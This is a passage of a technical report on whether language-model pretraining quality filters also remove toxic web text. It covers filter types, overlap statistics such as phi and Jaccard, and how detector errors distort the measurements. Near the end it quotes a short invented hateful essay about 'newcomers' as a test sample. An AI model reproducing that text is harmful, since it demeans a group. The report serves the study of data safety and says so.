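# Do quality filters remove toxic web text? The overlap between toxicity and low quality scores in language-model training data

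## Background: how web pages are filtered and why the two filters might overlap

A large language model is first trained on a pretraining corpus, a body of text so large that most of it has to come from the web. Much of the web makes poor training material, so developers run quality filters, which are automatic rules or models that keep the documents that look useful for training. Toxicity detectors are word lists or models that flag a document as abusive, hateful, obscene, threatening or otherwise harmful. Many developers have run only quality filters, so it would help if those filters already removed most of what toxicity detectors flag. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists 17 well-known models, from BERT to the first LLaMA, and records a quality filter for all of them but a toxicity filter for only four.

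### From crawl to corpus

Most open corpora begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that dates back to 2007. Its crawler fetched 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in two weeks of August 2026 (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). Developers usually pool many such crawls, and FineWeb, an unusually well-documented open corpus, draws on 96. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe how they built the corpus and tested the main steps by training small models on the output.

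Penedo and colleagues first extracted the text from the raw web pages. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of each page, but it keeps a lot of menus and boilerplate, and models trained on the extracted text did better. The researchers used a blocklist of web addresses to remove adult sites, and kept pages that a small language-identification classifier scored at least 0.65 for English. After a first batch of quality rules, about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) remained. To remove duplicates, they compared documents by their five-word sequences, grouped those at least 75% alike and kept one from each group, which left 20 trillion tokens. More quality rules cut the total to 15 trillion.

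Deduplication can change the quality of the text that remains. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 crawls at once, the text they kept from a 2013 crawl was worse than the text they removed, with more advertisements and more incoherent lists of keywords. They deduplicated each crawl separately instead.

A newer pipeline gives a sense of the proportions in documents. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, started from twelve years of Common Crawl and reported what was left after each stage:

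| Stage | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Raw pages | 184.9 |
| Exact duplicates removed | 41.4 |
| Spam and adult sites blocked | 39.1 |
| Rules applied | 34.2 |
| Low model scores for writing, coherence, completeness or safety removed | 23.2 |
| Near-duplicates removed | 6.4 |

Removing duplicates accounts for about nine-tenths of that reduction. The share removed by quality filtering depends heavily on the settings. By Li and colleagues' count, the conventional rules at their usual thresholds would have left 12.7 billion documents, while their own looser set left 34.2 billion. So any claim about how much toxic text "quality filtering" removes is specific to a particular filter and threshold.

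Pipelines filter for harmful content at different stages. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), puts toxicity filtering last, after quality filtering and deduplication. FineWeb and CuraWeb block adult sites early on, and CuraWeb also discards unsafe pages in the same pass as incoherent ones. The *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) pipeline adds a dedicated classifier for sensitive content alongside its quality filters. Because pipelines combine these filters, it is hard to tell how much each one removes. If a finished corpus contains less pornography than the raw crawl did, the blocklist may account for most of the reduction and the quality filter for very little.

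### What a quality score measures

Quality filters fall into four main families. Rule-based filters check surface features such as line length, punctuation and repetition. A perplexity filter uses a small language model trained on clean text, typically Wikipedia, and discards pages that the model predicts poorly. A reference-similarity classifier learns to distinguish a chosen set of good texts from ordinary web pages. Developers then rank crawled pages by the classifier's score and keep the top fraction, a procedure that *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) examines. An educational-value classifier is trained to predict a large language model's ratings of how useful pages are for teaching. Penedo and colleagues built one from a Llama 3 model's ratings of 460,000 pages, and the pages it scored 3 or more out of 5 became FineWeb-Edu, a 1.3-trillion-token subset.

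A quality filter gives each document a quality score, with higher meaning better. Depending on the filter, the score measures how predictable the text is, how closely it resembles some reference text, or how educational it seems. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a careful reader would think well of the page. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a FineWeb-Edu classifier scored the output of Poison Fountain, machine-generated text meant to spoil AI training data, above ordinary FineWeb pages, possibly because most of it imitates technical documentation. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), human annotators rated 100 pages on the FineWeb-Edu criteria, and their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. Those pages were hard cases, chosen because rewording them had changed the classifier's score the most, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

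Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for toxicity or quality. When they call a document "toxic" or "quality", they mean only that it triggers a classifier. This report uses both words the same way, and a flagged document is one that a toxicity detector marks as toxic, whether or not a human reader would agree.

### Toxic text and text about harm

The usual definition of toxicity is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language" likely to make someone leave a discussion, which Wang and colleagues adopt from earlier work. This definition suits comment threads but is too narrow for the whole web. Hateful text attacks people for belonging to a group, and it can do so in measured prose. Sexually explicit text depicts sex graphically and may contain no hostility. Hazardous text, such as a guide to financial fraud, gives practical help with harming others or oneself,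 and it can be polite.

Toxicity detectors target some kinds of harmful text and not others. C4, an early web corpus, excludes any page that contains a word from a public list of obscenities. Perspective API, a widely used classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores text from 0 to 1 and was trained on online comments that people had marked for profanity, identity-based negativity, insults or threats. Neither method targets fraud guides. Jigsaw also suggests cut-offs anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose, so even one detector can flag many documents or few.

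A word list also cannot distinguish pages that promote harm from pages that discuss it. A newspaper report of a riot, the judgment in an assault trial and a hospital's page on self-harm all contain the vocabulary of harm, but none of them promotes what it describes. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sorts harm into five categories (hate and violence, ideological harm such as disinformation, sexual content, illegal activity, and self-inflicted harm). Within each category, it separates "Toxic" pages, which carry harmful intent, from "Topical" ones, which discuss the subject. Under illegal activity, for example, an IBM explainer on ethical hacking is Topical and a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is Toxic.

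Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o label a million FineWeb pages, and it classified 10.6% as Topical (about harm) and 3.9% as Toxic (harmful themselves). A detector that doesn't distinguish between them could discard nearly three Topical pages for every Toxic one.

### Why the filters might agree, and why they might not

Longpre and colleagues call it "reasonable to assume" that high toxicity goes with low quality, and it is. Pornographic spam tends to consist of search keywords and repeated link text, with few full sentences. Abusive comment threads tend to have short, misspelt, unpunctuated lines. FineWeb's rules drop a page if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters, or if no more than 12% of them end in punctuation, so either kind of page could easily fail without any rule about sex or insults. Model-based filters could also reject these pages because they look nothing like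 Wikipedia and have very little educational value.

Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Data Everywhere*, ran classifiers for subject, quality and toxicity over more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots. Adult pages and online communities were mostly of low quality and had the highest percentages of toxic content. Li and colleagues' model-based filter also removed adult and community pages at well above the average rate, mainly for defects in the writing such as garbled text and broken sentences. That filter also used a safety score, though, so it may have removed some pages for reasons unrelated to the writing.

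This assumption is doubtful because quality filters are not designed to detect harm. Longpre and colleagues describe classifier-based quality filters as positively defined, meaning that developers specify the text they want and remove everything else, while toxicity filters are negatively defined and specify only what to remove. A page can easily match both the text developers want and the text they want to remove. An essay in favour of ethnic cleansing may have well-formed paragraphs and footnotes, and clear instructions for committing fraud might look like good teaching material.

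Novels also contain profanity. Longpre and colleagues found that the books in the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, were markedly more profane, toxic and sexual than the rest of the collection but also had higher predicted quality. Parmar and colleagues found a similar pattern in web pages. Their "sensitive subjects" category had the third-highest share of high-quality pages of any domain, and it also had high toxicity scores. Most of those pages were news articles, apparently well-written reports on topics such as war and protests.

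The news articles are a different kind of counterexample from the hateful essay. They are presumably text about harm, so most developers would want a quality filter to keep them. They show that the two classifiers disagree, but not that quality filters let through pages that would do damage, as well-written hatred does if there is much of it.

Even if every toxic page were low-quality, we would still expect limited overlap because most low-quality web text is harmless. Menus, product listings and keyword lists, for example, are poor training material but not offensive. Mendu and colleagues noticed that raw Common Crawl has a larger share of shopping pages than C4 or FineWeb, which they attribute to the quality filters.

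### What hangs on the answer

The question is whether quality filters keep a smaller fraction of toxic pages than of other pages, and how much smaller. Counting the toxic pages a filter discards is not enough, because a filter that discarded two-thirds of all pages at random would discard about two-thirds of the toxic ones.

If quality filters keep hardly any toxic pages, a separate safety filter mostly just shrinks the training data, and the loss can be considerable. In the experiments behind *FLUX* (2026), a filtering stage that rejected whole documents left 44.8% fewer tokens than a version with only address and language filters. C4's bad-word rule accounts for only part of that loss, because the stage applied several rules. The developers then switched to removing only the lines that contained bad words. Lost text may also matter more than developers used to think. *A Bitter Lesson for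 Data Filtering* (2026) compared filtered corpora with the pool they came from and found that, with larger models, the unfiltered pool eventually beat every filtered version. Toxicity filters also remove text that isn't abusive. Wang and colleagues cite two studies in which detoxifying the data removed minority dialects and mentions of minority groups.

If quality filters keep toxic pages at about the same rate as other pages, the label "high-quality" is no evidence that a corpus is safe. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports and identified eight strategies that developers use against harmful content, including quality-based filtering. After testing quality-based filtering, they concluded that "quality is not a proxy of safety". *Safety Pretraining* (2025) also reports that toxic content persists in corpora after the usual heuristic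 filtering, and it calls for every new dataset to come with a safety report card. At present, outsiders often have little information to judge by. Stranisci and Hardmeier list ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports mention no strategy for filtering harmful text.

Estimates of how much toxic text survives filtering also depend on the detector's accuracy. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used a safety classifier that marked 4.7% of documents as harmful in a corpus already weighted towards high-quality text. But in an audit of 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe, 61% were benign.

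A quality filter could also keep toxic pages at a higher rate than other pages. The toxic share of the corpus would then rise even as the number of toxic pages fell.

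## How overlap is measured, and how detector errors distort it

To find out whether a quality filter removes toxic pages in particular, researchers have to sort the same pages both by whether they are toxic and by whether the filter kept them, which gives four counts.

| | Discarded | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | a | b |
| Not toxic | c | d |

The retention rate of a group of pages is the share of it that the filter keeps. Toxic pages have a retention rate of b/(a + b), and the overall rate is (b + d)/N, where N is the number of pages in the pool. The toxic share is (a + b)/N before filtering and b/(b + d) afterwards. One equation connects these quantities:

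toxic share after = toxic share before × (retention rate of toxic pages ÷ overall retention rate)

If a filter keeps 2% of toxic pages and 10% of all pages, the ratio of the two rates is 0.2, so the toxic share falls to a fifth of its old value. If it keeps 10% of both, the toxic share doesn't change.

Two other statistics summarise the whole table. Jaccard overlap compares the set of toxic pages with the set of discarded pages. It is the number of pages in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them, or a/(a + b + c). The phi coefficient is the ordinary Pearson correlation applied to two yes-or-no labels, here "toxic" and "discarded":

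φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Phi is 0 if the filter discards toxic and non-toxic pages at the same rate, positive if it discards toxic pages at a higher rate, and negative if it discards them at a lower rate. Phi is 1 only if the filter discards every toxic page and nothing else.

### Why an effective filter can have a low correlation

Suppose that 40,000 of 1,000,000 pages are toxic and that a quality filter keeps 100,000 pages in total. The statistics then depend only on how many of the kept pages are toxic:

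| Toxic pages kept | Toxic pages removed | Toxic share after | Jaccard overlap | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 80% | 8% | 0.0352 | −0.068 |
| 4,000 | 90% | 4% | 0.0398 | 0 |
| 800 | 98% | 0.8% | 0.0435 | 0.054 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.0444 | 0.068 |

A filter that ignores toxicity keeps about 4,000 toxic pages. It removes 90% of toxic pages, but only because it removes 90% of all pages, so the toxic share stays at 4%. A filter that keeps 8,000 removes 80% of toxic pages but doubles the toxic share.

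A filter that keeps only 800 toxic pages removes 98% of all toxic pages and cuts the toxic share from 4% to 0.8%, which is most of what a safety filter would do. But its phi is only about 0.054, which most people would read as no relationship, and its Jaccard overlap is barely higher than that of the filter that ignores toxicity.

Both statistics are low because the filter discards 900,000 pages and only 40,000 pages are toxic. At least 860,000 of the discarded pages must therefore be harmless, and each one counts as a disagreement between the two labels. With these totals, phi can't exceed 0.068 even if the filter removes every toxic page. More generally, if t is the toxic share and k the overall retention rate, and the filter discards at least as many pages as are toxic, the maximum is

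φ(max) = √[t × k / ((1 − t)(1 − k))]

Dividing phi by this maximum gives a more useful number. Here 0.054 divided by 0.068 is about 0.8, so the filter kept 80% fewer toxic pages than it would have if its scores were unrelated to toxicity. Subtracting the ratio of retention rates, 0.2, from 1 gives the same answer with less work.

A much weaker filter can have the same phi. If a lenient filter discards only 100,000 of the million pages, and 7,200 of those are toxic, its phi is again 0.054. But it has removed only 18% of the toxic pages and lowered the toxic share from 4% to about 3.6%. So a low correlation does not by itself show that a quality filter misses toxic text. Published correlations between filters, such as those for the open corpus Dolma, are hard to interpret without the total number of pages each filter flags.

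All these calculations need both labels for the pool of pages that the filter started from. Many published toxicity figures come from corpora that developers had already filtered, so they cover only the "kept" column. For example, Futeral, Zebaze and colleagues (2024) built *mOSCAR*, a web corpus of text and images in 163 languages. They discarded 70.6% of documents for having too little text, removed duplicates, and only then searched for toxic words. That search removed between about 0.5% and 2.1% of the remaining documents, depending on how much text the language had. The toxic share of the discarded 70.6% is unknown.

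### What a flagged rate depends on

A million pages are too many to label by hand, so in practice the "toxic" row of the table contains the pages that a detector flagged. The size of that row depends on the detector, the threshold, and whether the detector scores whole pages or pieces of them.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls Perspective API the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement. According to documentation quoted on GitHub, its score estimates the probability that a reader would perceive a comment as toxic. A threshold of 0.5 therefore selects text that a reader would more likely than not find toxic. A score of 0.9 rather than 0.6 indicates a higher probability that a reader would find the text toxic, but not necessarily more severe toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* also lists separate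 scores for insults, threats, profanity, identity attacks and sexually explicit text, so "flagged by Perspective" can refer to any of several scores.

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) applied the main toxicity score to a corpus of 339 billion tokens from 15 datasets, with most of the text coming from Common Crawl. They split the documents into samples of 2,000 tokens, roughly the amount their models process at once, and scored each sample. The API flagged 4.14% of the samples at a threshold of 0.5 and 8.07% at 0.4, so lowering the threshold by 0.1 almost doubled the amount of text labeled toxic. More than a quarter of the samples scored 0.2 or higher.

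The flagged rate also varied widely between datasets. The API flagged 18% of samples from BookCorpus2, a collection of books, and 11% from a set of web pages chosen for their story-like style. It flagged less than 1% of samples from Wikipedia and from the programming site Stack Exchange, and only 0.1% of medical research grant summaries. A corpus can therefore look safer just because its developers included less fiction.

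The 4.14% figure is close to the 4.7% of documents that *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports as harmful, but they measure different things. The 4.14% is the share of 2,000-token samples that resemble toxic comments. The 4.7% is the share of whole documents, with duplicates counted once, that a different model rated as at least moderately unsafe on a scale that also covers illegal activity and private information. The same harmful documents made up 5.5% of the tokens in the training corpus, which repeats some documents several times. The harmful share therefore depends on whether researchers count documents or tokens, even with the same detector and threshold.

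Flagged rates from Perspective may also be impossible to reproduce. Prabhumoye and colleagues warn that its makers regularly update the models, which can change the scores. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. After that, researchers won't be able to check an earlier result by rescoring the corpus with the live API.

### Long pages and short ones

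Detectors often flag long documents more readily because there is more text that might contain something objectionable. The effect is clearest with word lists. C4's rule drops a page that contains a single listed word, and a novel has far more words that could match than a product description does. Futeral and colleagues required at least two different listed words, partly because words such as "breast" have innocent uses, but a long page is still more likely to meet that threshold.

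Model-based detectors can have the same problem. Many models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so researchers divide a long page into chunks and score each one. *Safety Pretraining* uses the highest chunk score as the page's score. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, it will wrongly flag about 1% of harmless one-chunk pages. If errors in different chunks were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of harmless 20-chunk pages. Chunks from the same page are similar, so the real increase is probably smaller.

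Scoring a page by its most toxic paragraph makes sense because a model trained on a page with nine pleasant paragraphs and one death threat is still trained on the threat. But this rule makes the share of pages flagged hard to compare between corpora with different page lengths.

Scoring a whole document can instead lower its toxicity score, because harmless text dilutes the harmful part. Prabhumoye and colleagues scored ten documents whole and then in chunks of 2,000 characters, averaging the chunk scores. For eight of the ten, the average was higher than the whole-document score. One document of 9,917 characters scored 0.09 whole, 0.21 in 2,000-character chunks and 0.24 in 5,000-character chunks. Its rank among the ten also changed, from fifth-lowest when scored whole to eighth-lowest in 5,000-character chunks. Ten documents are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but they show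 that chunk size can change which pages exceed a threshold.

In another experiment, the same researchers filtered whole documents at the 0.5 threshold and removed 2.5% of them, compared with 4.14% of samples. Dilution may explain part of the difference. Another possible reason is that a long toxic document, such as a book, counts as one document but many samples.

Page length affects measured overlap because it can influence both the toxicity detector and the quality filter. Filtering rules often discard very short pages, as mOSCAR's did. If a detector mostly flags long pages, the flagged pages will pass such rules at a high rate, and the filter will look worse at removing toxic text than it is. Comparing flagged and unflagged pages of similar length is one way to check for this.

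### How *Safety Pretraining* scores a page

*Safety Pretraining* uses a broader definition of harm than Perspective does. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate a subset of FineWeb from 0 to 5 and briefly give its reason. Higher scores mean less safe text:

| Score | Examples from the instructions |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe; suitable for children |
| 1 | Mild profanity such as "damn"; passing references to alcohol |
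| 2 | Minor personal insults; mild medical or financial advice without a disclaimer |
| 3 | Insults to social groups; non-graphic sexual content; brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crime |
| 4 | Slurs; extremist beliefs; conspiracy theories; detailed references to illegal activities |
| 5 | Hate speech; violent threats; instructions for illegal acts; private personal information |

A page receives the highest score that applies to any part of it. Brief mentions of crime are enough for a 3, so an ordinary court report could receive the same score as an insult to an ethnic group. A threshold of 3 will therefore include much text that discusses harm without promoting it.

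Rating hundreds of billions of tokens with GPT-4o-mini would have cost too much, so the researchers used two cheaper classifiers. One was Qwen 2.5-7B, an open language model, which they gave the same instructions as GPT-4o-mini. The other was a fine-tuned embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that a simple classifier can sort. Its training set contained 30,000 FineWeb pages, most of them safe, so the researchers added 9,000 texts from the message board 4chan, the ToxiGen dataset of toxic statements, and a collection of toxic comments from Jigsaw. They used the higher of the two classifiers' scores as the final score.

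Taking the higher score misses fewer harmful pages but produces more false alarms, a trade-off the researchers chose deliberately. On held-out pages rated by GPT-4o-mini, the combined score caught 95% of those rated 1 or higher and 75% of those rated 3 or higher. But it was worse than the embedding model alone at assigning the exact score.

Older detectors did much worse on this test. Llama Guard, Meta's model for moderating chatbot conversations, caught 26% of the pages rated 3 or higher. A profanity checker of the kind used on the Pile caught 9%. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, which was given broad instructions. A study that relied on profanity alone would therefore cover little of this wider category of harm, but the 9% figure doesn't mean that a profanity checker misses nine-tenths of the swearing.

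Some of the language models the researchers tried and rejected were far too sensitive. Llama 3.1-8B gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure", because the article had jokingly called the sun a massive glowing ball that sends radiation at people. A small Qwen model gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergartens, citing illegal activity. The page was repetitive and stuffed with search keywords, so a good quality filter might well discard it. The false alarm would then have been counted as toxic text that the filter successfully removed.

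### An audit of flagged pages

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* scored documents from a pool of about 1.15 trillion tokens, using the larger embedding classifier that the *Safety Pretraining* team had released, without the second language model. The classifier rated 77.4% of the documents safe, 9.7% minimally unsafe and 8.2% mildly unsafe. The researchers treated scores of 3 and above as harmful. Of all documents, 2.7% scored 3, 1.0% scored 4 and 1.0% scored 5.

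They then had Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model from Anthropic, re-rate samples of the flagged documents. Of the 975 documents originally rated 5, or severe, Claude gave only 2.7% the same score. The 61% described earlier as benign are those it scored 0 or 1. Typical false alarms were search-engine spam, lists of piracy keywords, source code, safety data sheets for chemicals, and WHOIS records, which list the registered owners of web domains. The scoring instructions may explain some of these. For example, WHOIS records can contain names and addresses, and private information disclosed without consent scores a 5 under the instructions.

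Scores of 3 and 4 were also unreliable. Claude lowered the rating of 85% of the documents that the classifier had scored 3, and of 98% of those it had scored 4. Since 3 is the lowest score that counts as harmful, 85% of the documents in the largest flagged group were not harmful by Claude's standard. Even if every document scored 4 were harmful, along with every document scored 5 that Claude did not call benign, harmful documents among those flagged would make up at most about 1.8% of the corpus, not 4.7%. The true figure could be much lower.

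Claude is also a model, so the audit measures disagreement between two models, not error against human judgment. The researchers drew both samples from flagged documents, so the audit can't show how many harmful documents the classifier missed. As a rough guide, in the *Safety Pretraining* tests the classifier missed about a third of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had rated 3 or higher.

The researchers could tolerate false alarms because they were adding short moral reflections to the flagged documents, and a reflection on a harmless document does little damage. False alarms are a bigger problem for someone who uses the same flags to measure overlap with a quality filter, because they can distort the measurement.

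### How wrong flags change the measured overlap

The audit's typical false alarms include spam, keyword lists and domain records, which quality filters tend to discard. A detector that flags a lot of such text will therefore overlap with a quality filter even if the filter removes nothing toxic.

Suppose again that a quality filter keeps 10% of a million pages and a detector flags 40,000, but that only half of the flags are correct. The filter discards 90% of the truly toxic pages, the same as its overall rate, so their share of the corpus stays at 2%. But it discards 99% of the false alarms because they are junk. A researcher who trusts the detector will find that the filter discards 94.5% of flagged pages and lowers their share from 4% to 2.2%, so it will appear to have nearly halved the toxicity of the corpus.

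The general formula is a weighted average. If p is the detector's precision (the proportion of flags that are correct), then

apparent removal rate = p × removal rate of toxic pages + (1 − p) × removal rate of false alarms

With 61% false alarms, as in the group the classifier rated severe, the apparent rate in this example would rise to about 95.5%, again with no effect on toxic text.

False alarms on well-written text have the opposite effect. Suppose a filter discards 90% of all pages and 98% of the truly toxic ones. If half of the flagged pages are actually news reports about violence, and the filter discards only 80% of those because they are well written, it will discard 89% of the flagged pages. This excellent filter would then appear slightly more likely to keep toxic pages than the average page. The worry is realistic, because Mendu and colleagues found nearly three FineWeb pages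 about harm for every harmful page.

Toxic pages that the detector misses can also distort the result. Politely written hatred, for example, may escape both the detector and the quality filter. Suppose that a filter keeps 100,000 of a million pages. It discards 98% of the 40,000 pages correctly flagged as toxic, but only 80% of another 20,000 toxic pages that are well written and that the detector missed. The flagged share falls from 4% to 0.8%, while the true toxic share falls only from 6% to 4.8%.

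Detector errors unrelated to quality are less misleading. If the false alarms were a random selection of pages, the filter would discard them at its usual 90% rate, pulling the apparent discard rate for toxic pages towards 90%. This would make a real relationship between toxicity and quality look weaker, but could not create one. Errors that depend on how well a page is written are more serious, and the examples from the audit suggest that they are common.

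Futeral and colleagues checked by hand 1,000 English pages and 1,000 French pages that their word list had removed, and found toxic content in 568. That is 28% if the count covers all 2,000 pages, or 57% if it covers only 1,000. Either way, a large fraction of the removed pages were harmless, even though a page needed two listed words to be removed. The researchers had explicitly put catching unsafe pages ahead of avoiding false alarms in an earlier filter for adult content, accepting that they would lose some safe text.

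To correct an overlap estimate, researchers would need to read one sample of pages the quality filter kept and another of pages it discarded, including some in each that the detector hadn't flagged. This takes a lot of reading because toxic pages are rare. If 0.8% of kept pages are toxic, someone who reads 1,000 of them at random will find about eight, and could easily find four or twelve by chance. It is more efficient to read a larger fraction of the pages with high detector scores, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

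### Detectors trained on tweets

A detector that is accurate on one kind of text can fail completely on another. In *Perplexed by Quality* (2022), Jansen, Tong and colleagues wanted to label harmful pages in OSCAR, a multilingual corpus drawn from Common Crawl. Labelled web pages were scarce, so they trained detectors on about 80,000 tweets, slightly more than half of which others had labelled as hate speech or cyberbullying.

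The detectors did well on tweets outside their training data. DistilBERT, a compact neural network, reached an F1 score of 91%, and fastText, a much faster classifier that represents a text by its words, reached 89%. F1 combines precision with recall, the proportion of harmful texts that a detector finds. These scores are averages over the harmful and harmless classes. On one gigabyte of OSCAR, the same DistilBERT detector flagged 78.7% of the pages and fastText flagged 74.8%, while OSCAR's existing labels marked only 23 pages as harmful. Those labels may have missed many harmful pages, but three-quarters of the web is not harmful, so the detectors must have flagged many harmless pages.

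Most of the pages such a detector flags can be harmless, partly because harmful text is much rarer on the web than in a balanced training set. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of harmful pages and 90% of harmless ones, and 1% of the pages in a corpus are harmful. It will flag 10.8% of the corpus, and only about one flag in twelve will be correct. That is still far less than 75%. To flag that much, the detectors must have misclassified most harmless web pages, which Jansen and colleagues attribute to the difference between tweets and web pages.

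They tested this explanation by training fastText on longer documents. The harmful examples were 3,292 OSCAR pages labelled as adult content, and the harmless ones were 3,420 documents from parts of the Pile that did not come from a web crawl, such as Wikipedia and a collection of emails. The new detector reached 91% on its own test set and still flagged 65.4% of the OSCAR sample.

The training data may explain this result. All the harmful examples were crawled web pages, and none of the harmless ones were. The classifier could score well on its test set by learning to tell crawled pages from curated text, but it would then flag ordinary shops and blogs because they look like web pages. A reference-similarity classifier used as a quality filter learns almost the same distinction, so a comparison of the two would probably show a strong overlap, but only because both had learned to recognise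 web pages. The team eventually switched to a perplexity method, which flagged about 1% of the sample.

An over-sensitive detector also inflates the Jaccard overlap, whatever data it was trained on. If a detector flags 75% of pages at random and a quality filter discards 90% of pages at random, the Jaccard overlap will be about 0.69. That is about 16 times the overlap of 0.0435 for the filter in the earlier example, even though that filter removed 98% of toxic pages.

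### A report card for training data

*Safety Pretraining* proposes a two-part safety report card for new datasets. The first part shows how a sample of the data is distributed over the six scores from 0 to 5. This is more informative than a single rate of flagged pages because readers can choose their own threshold. It also distinguishes a corpus with many pages at 3 and almost none at 5 from one with the reverse pattern, even if both have the same share of pages at 3 or above.

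The second part counts harmful phrases per million tokens in 14 categories, including violent crime, hate, privacy, election fraud and self-harm. The researchers wrote a list of phrases for each category and counted exact matches with the search tool Infini-gram. Anyone can repeat such a count without running a classifier, and the result doesn't depend on how researchers divide pages into chunks.

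However, the phrases are a crude measure of harm. The self-harm list includes "give up", "do it yourself" and "suicide hotline", the last of which is more likely to appear on a page that offers help. The defamation list includes "defamation lawsuit", and the hate list includes "hate speech", a term probably used more by people who criticize hate speech than by those who write it. The counts were lower in parts of the data with safer scores, so they track the classifier to some extent. But the researchers say that even their safer rewrites of harmful pages should not have counts of zero, because they still explain sensitive subjects. The counts therefore mostly measure how often a corpus discusses a subject.

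A card for a finished corpus also can't show what a quality filter contributed, for the same reason that a flagged rate can't. Developers would need to publish one card for the pages before quality filtering and another for the pages the filter kept, so that readers could compare the shares at each score. Hand-checking a sample from both sets would show how much of the change came from spam and domain records.

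## Rules and perplexity filters

Rule-based filters and perplexity filters are among the least compute-intensive quality filters, because they can process billions of pages without a neural network. Developers designed both to remove text that doesn't read like prose. They remove toxic pages only when they are also badly written, which is common in pornographic spam and much less common in hate speech.

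### What the rules check

Many open pipelines borrow from two sets of rules. Google researchers wrote one set for C4, and DeepMind published the other in 2021 with a language model called Gopher. The main rules are:

| Property | Rules |
|---|---|
| Length | Gopher: keep pages of 50 to 100,000 words. C4: drop pages with very few sentences |
| Words | Gopher: average word length must be 3 to 10 characters, and at least 80% of words must contain a letter |
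| Symbols | Gopher: drop pages with more than one hash sign or ellipsis per ten words. C4: drop pages with a curly bracket, which usually indicates code |
| Lines | Gopher: drop pages if over 90% of lines start with a bullet point. C4: delete lines without final punctuation |
| Stop words | Gopher: require at least two of "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with" |
| Repetition | Gopher: drop pages if over 30% of lines are duplicates, or if one two-word phrase makes up over 20% of the text |
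| Bad words | C4: drop pages that contain any word on a list of obscenities |

All but the last of these rules concern the form of a page. The stop-word rule only tests for connected English, and a racist pamphlet contains "the" and "of" as often as a recipe does. The bad-word rule is the only one related to meaning, but it just matches spellings, which is one reason it also removes harmless pages by and about minority groups.

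Developers still use rules like these. NVIDIA's *Heuristic Filtering* describes ready-made rules with adjustable thresholds that come with the company's toolkit for preparing training data.

*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, most of it from Common Crawl. Soldaini and colleagues applied all the Gopher rules, which marked 15.23% of the characters for removal. From C4 they took only the rule against paragraphs without final punctuation, which marked 22.73%. They left out the bad-word rule, so their quality filtering of web pages did not depend on what a page was about. The rules also missed some crude junk. Strings of 100 hyphens still appeared more than 60 million times in the filtered text, and the team had to write another rule to remove them.

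### How a perplexity filter scores a page

A perplexity filter replaces the list of rules with a single number. The best-known version is part of CCNet, a pipeline for cleaning Common Crawl. It uses an n-gram model, which estimates the probability of each word from the few words before it by counting how often such sequences occur in Wikipedia. For a page of N words, the perplexity is

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | the few words before wᵢ) ]

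where wᵢ is the i-th word and the sum runs over all N words. This is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. If the model gives four words probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1, their product is 0.0001 and the perplexity is 0.0001^(−1/4), or 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words. Text that resembles Wikipedia has a low perplexity, so the quality score rises as perplexity falls.

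CCNet sorts pages into three buckets by perplexity, and developers decide which to keep. In the crawls behind Dolma, 21.9% of pages were in the high-quality bucket, 28.5% in the medium and 49.6% in the low. Meta's LLaMA team used CCNet to discard low-quality pages but, as Soldaini and colleagues point out, didn't report the threshold. The Dolma team kept all three buckets, partly because earlier developers had argued against model-based filters and partly because of what they saw when reading pages from each bucket.

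Perplexity filters are good at identifying nonsense if the text is clean. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports a test on Nepenthes, a program that traps AI crawlers in endless pages of randomly generated prose. Only about 1% of these pages passed a perplexity filter after their HTML tags were removed. With the tags left in, 68.1% of the pages generated from books and 23.4% of those generated from web text passed. HTML tags are highly predictable, so they lower a page's perplexity even if its sentences make no sense.

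Text from Poison Fountain, which is also meant to spoil training data, is fluent. Two larger language models assigned it lower perplexity than ordinary FineWeb pages. So although a perplexity filter can remove incoherent sabotage, it is little use against fluent text like this.

### A hateful essay and a price list

The same problem arises with hatred. Consider two invented pages, each a few hundred words long. One is an essay in this style:

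> The newcomers from across the river have never belonged in this town. They are dishonest by nature, and our children will be safe only when the last of them has gone.

The other is a garden shop's price list:

> Garden hose 15 m £12.99
> Brass connector 13 mm £3.49
> Spray gun 8 settings £7.25

| Test | Hateful essay | Price list |
|---|---|---|
| At least two stop words | Passes | Fails |
| At least 80% of words contain a letter | Passes | Fails (60%) |
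| Lines end in punctuation | Passes | Fails |
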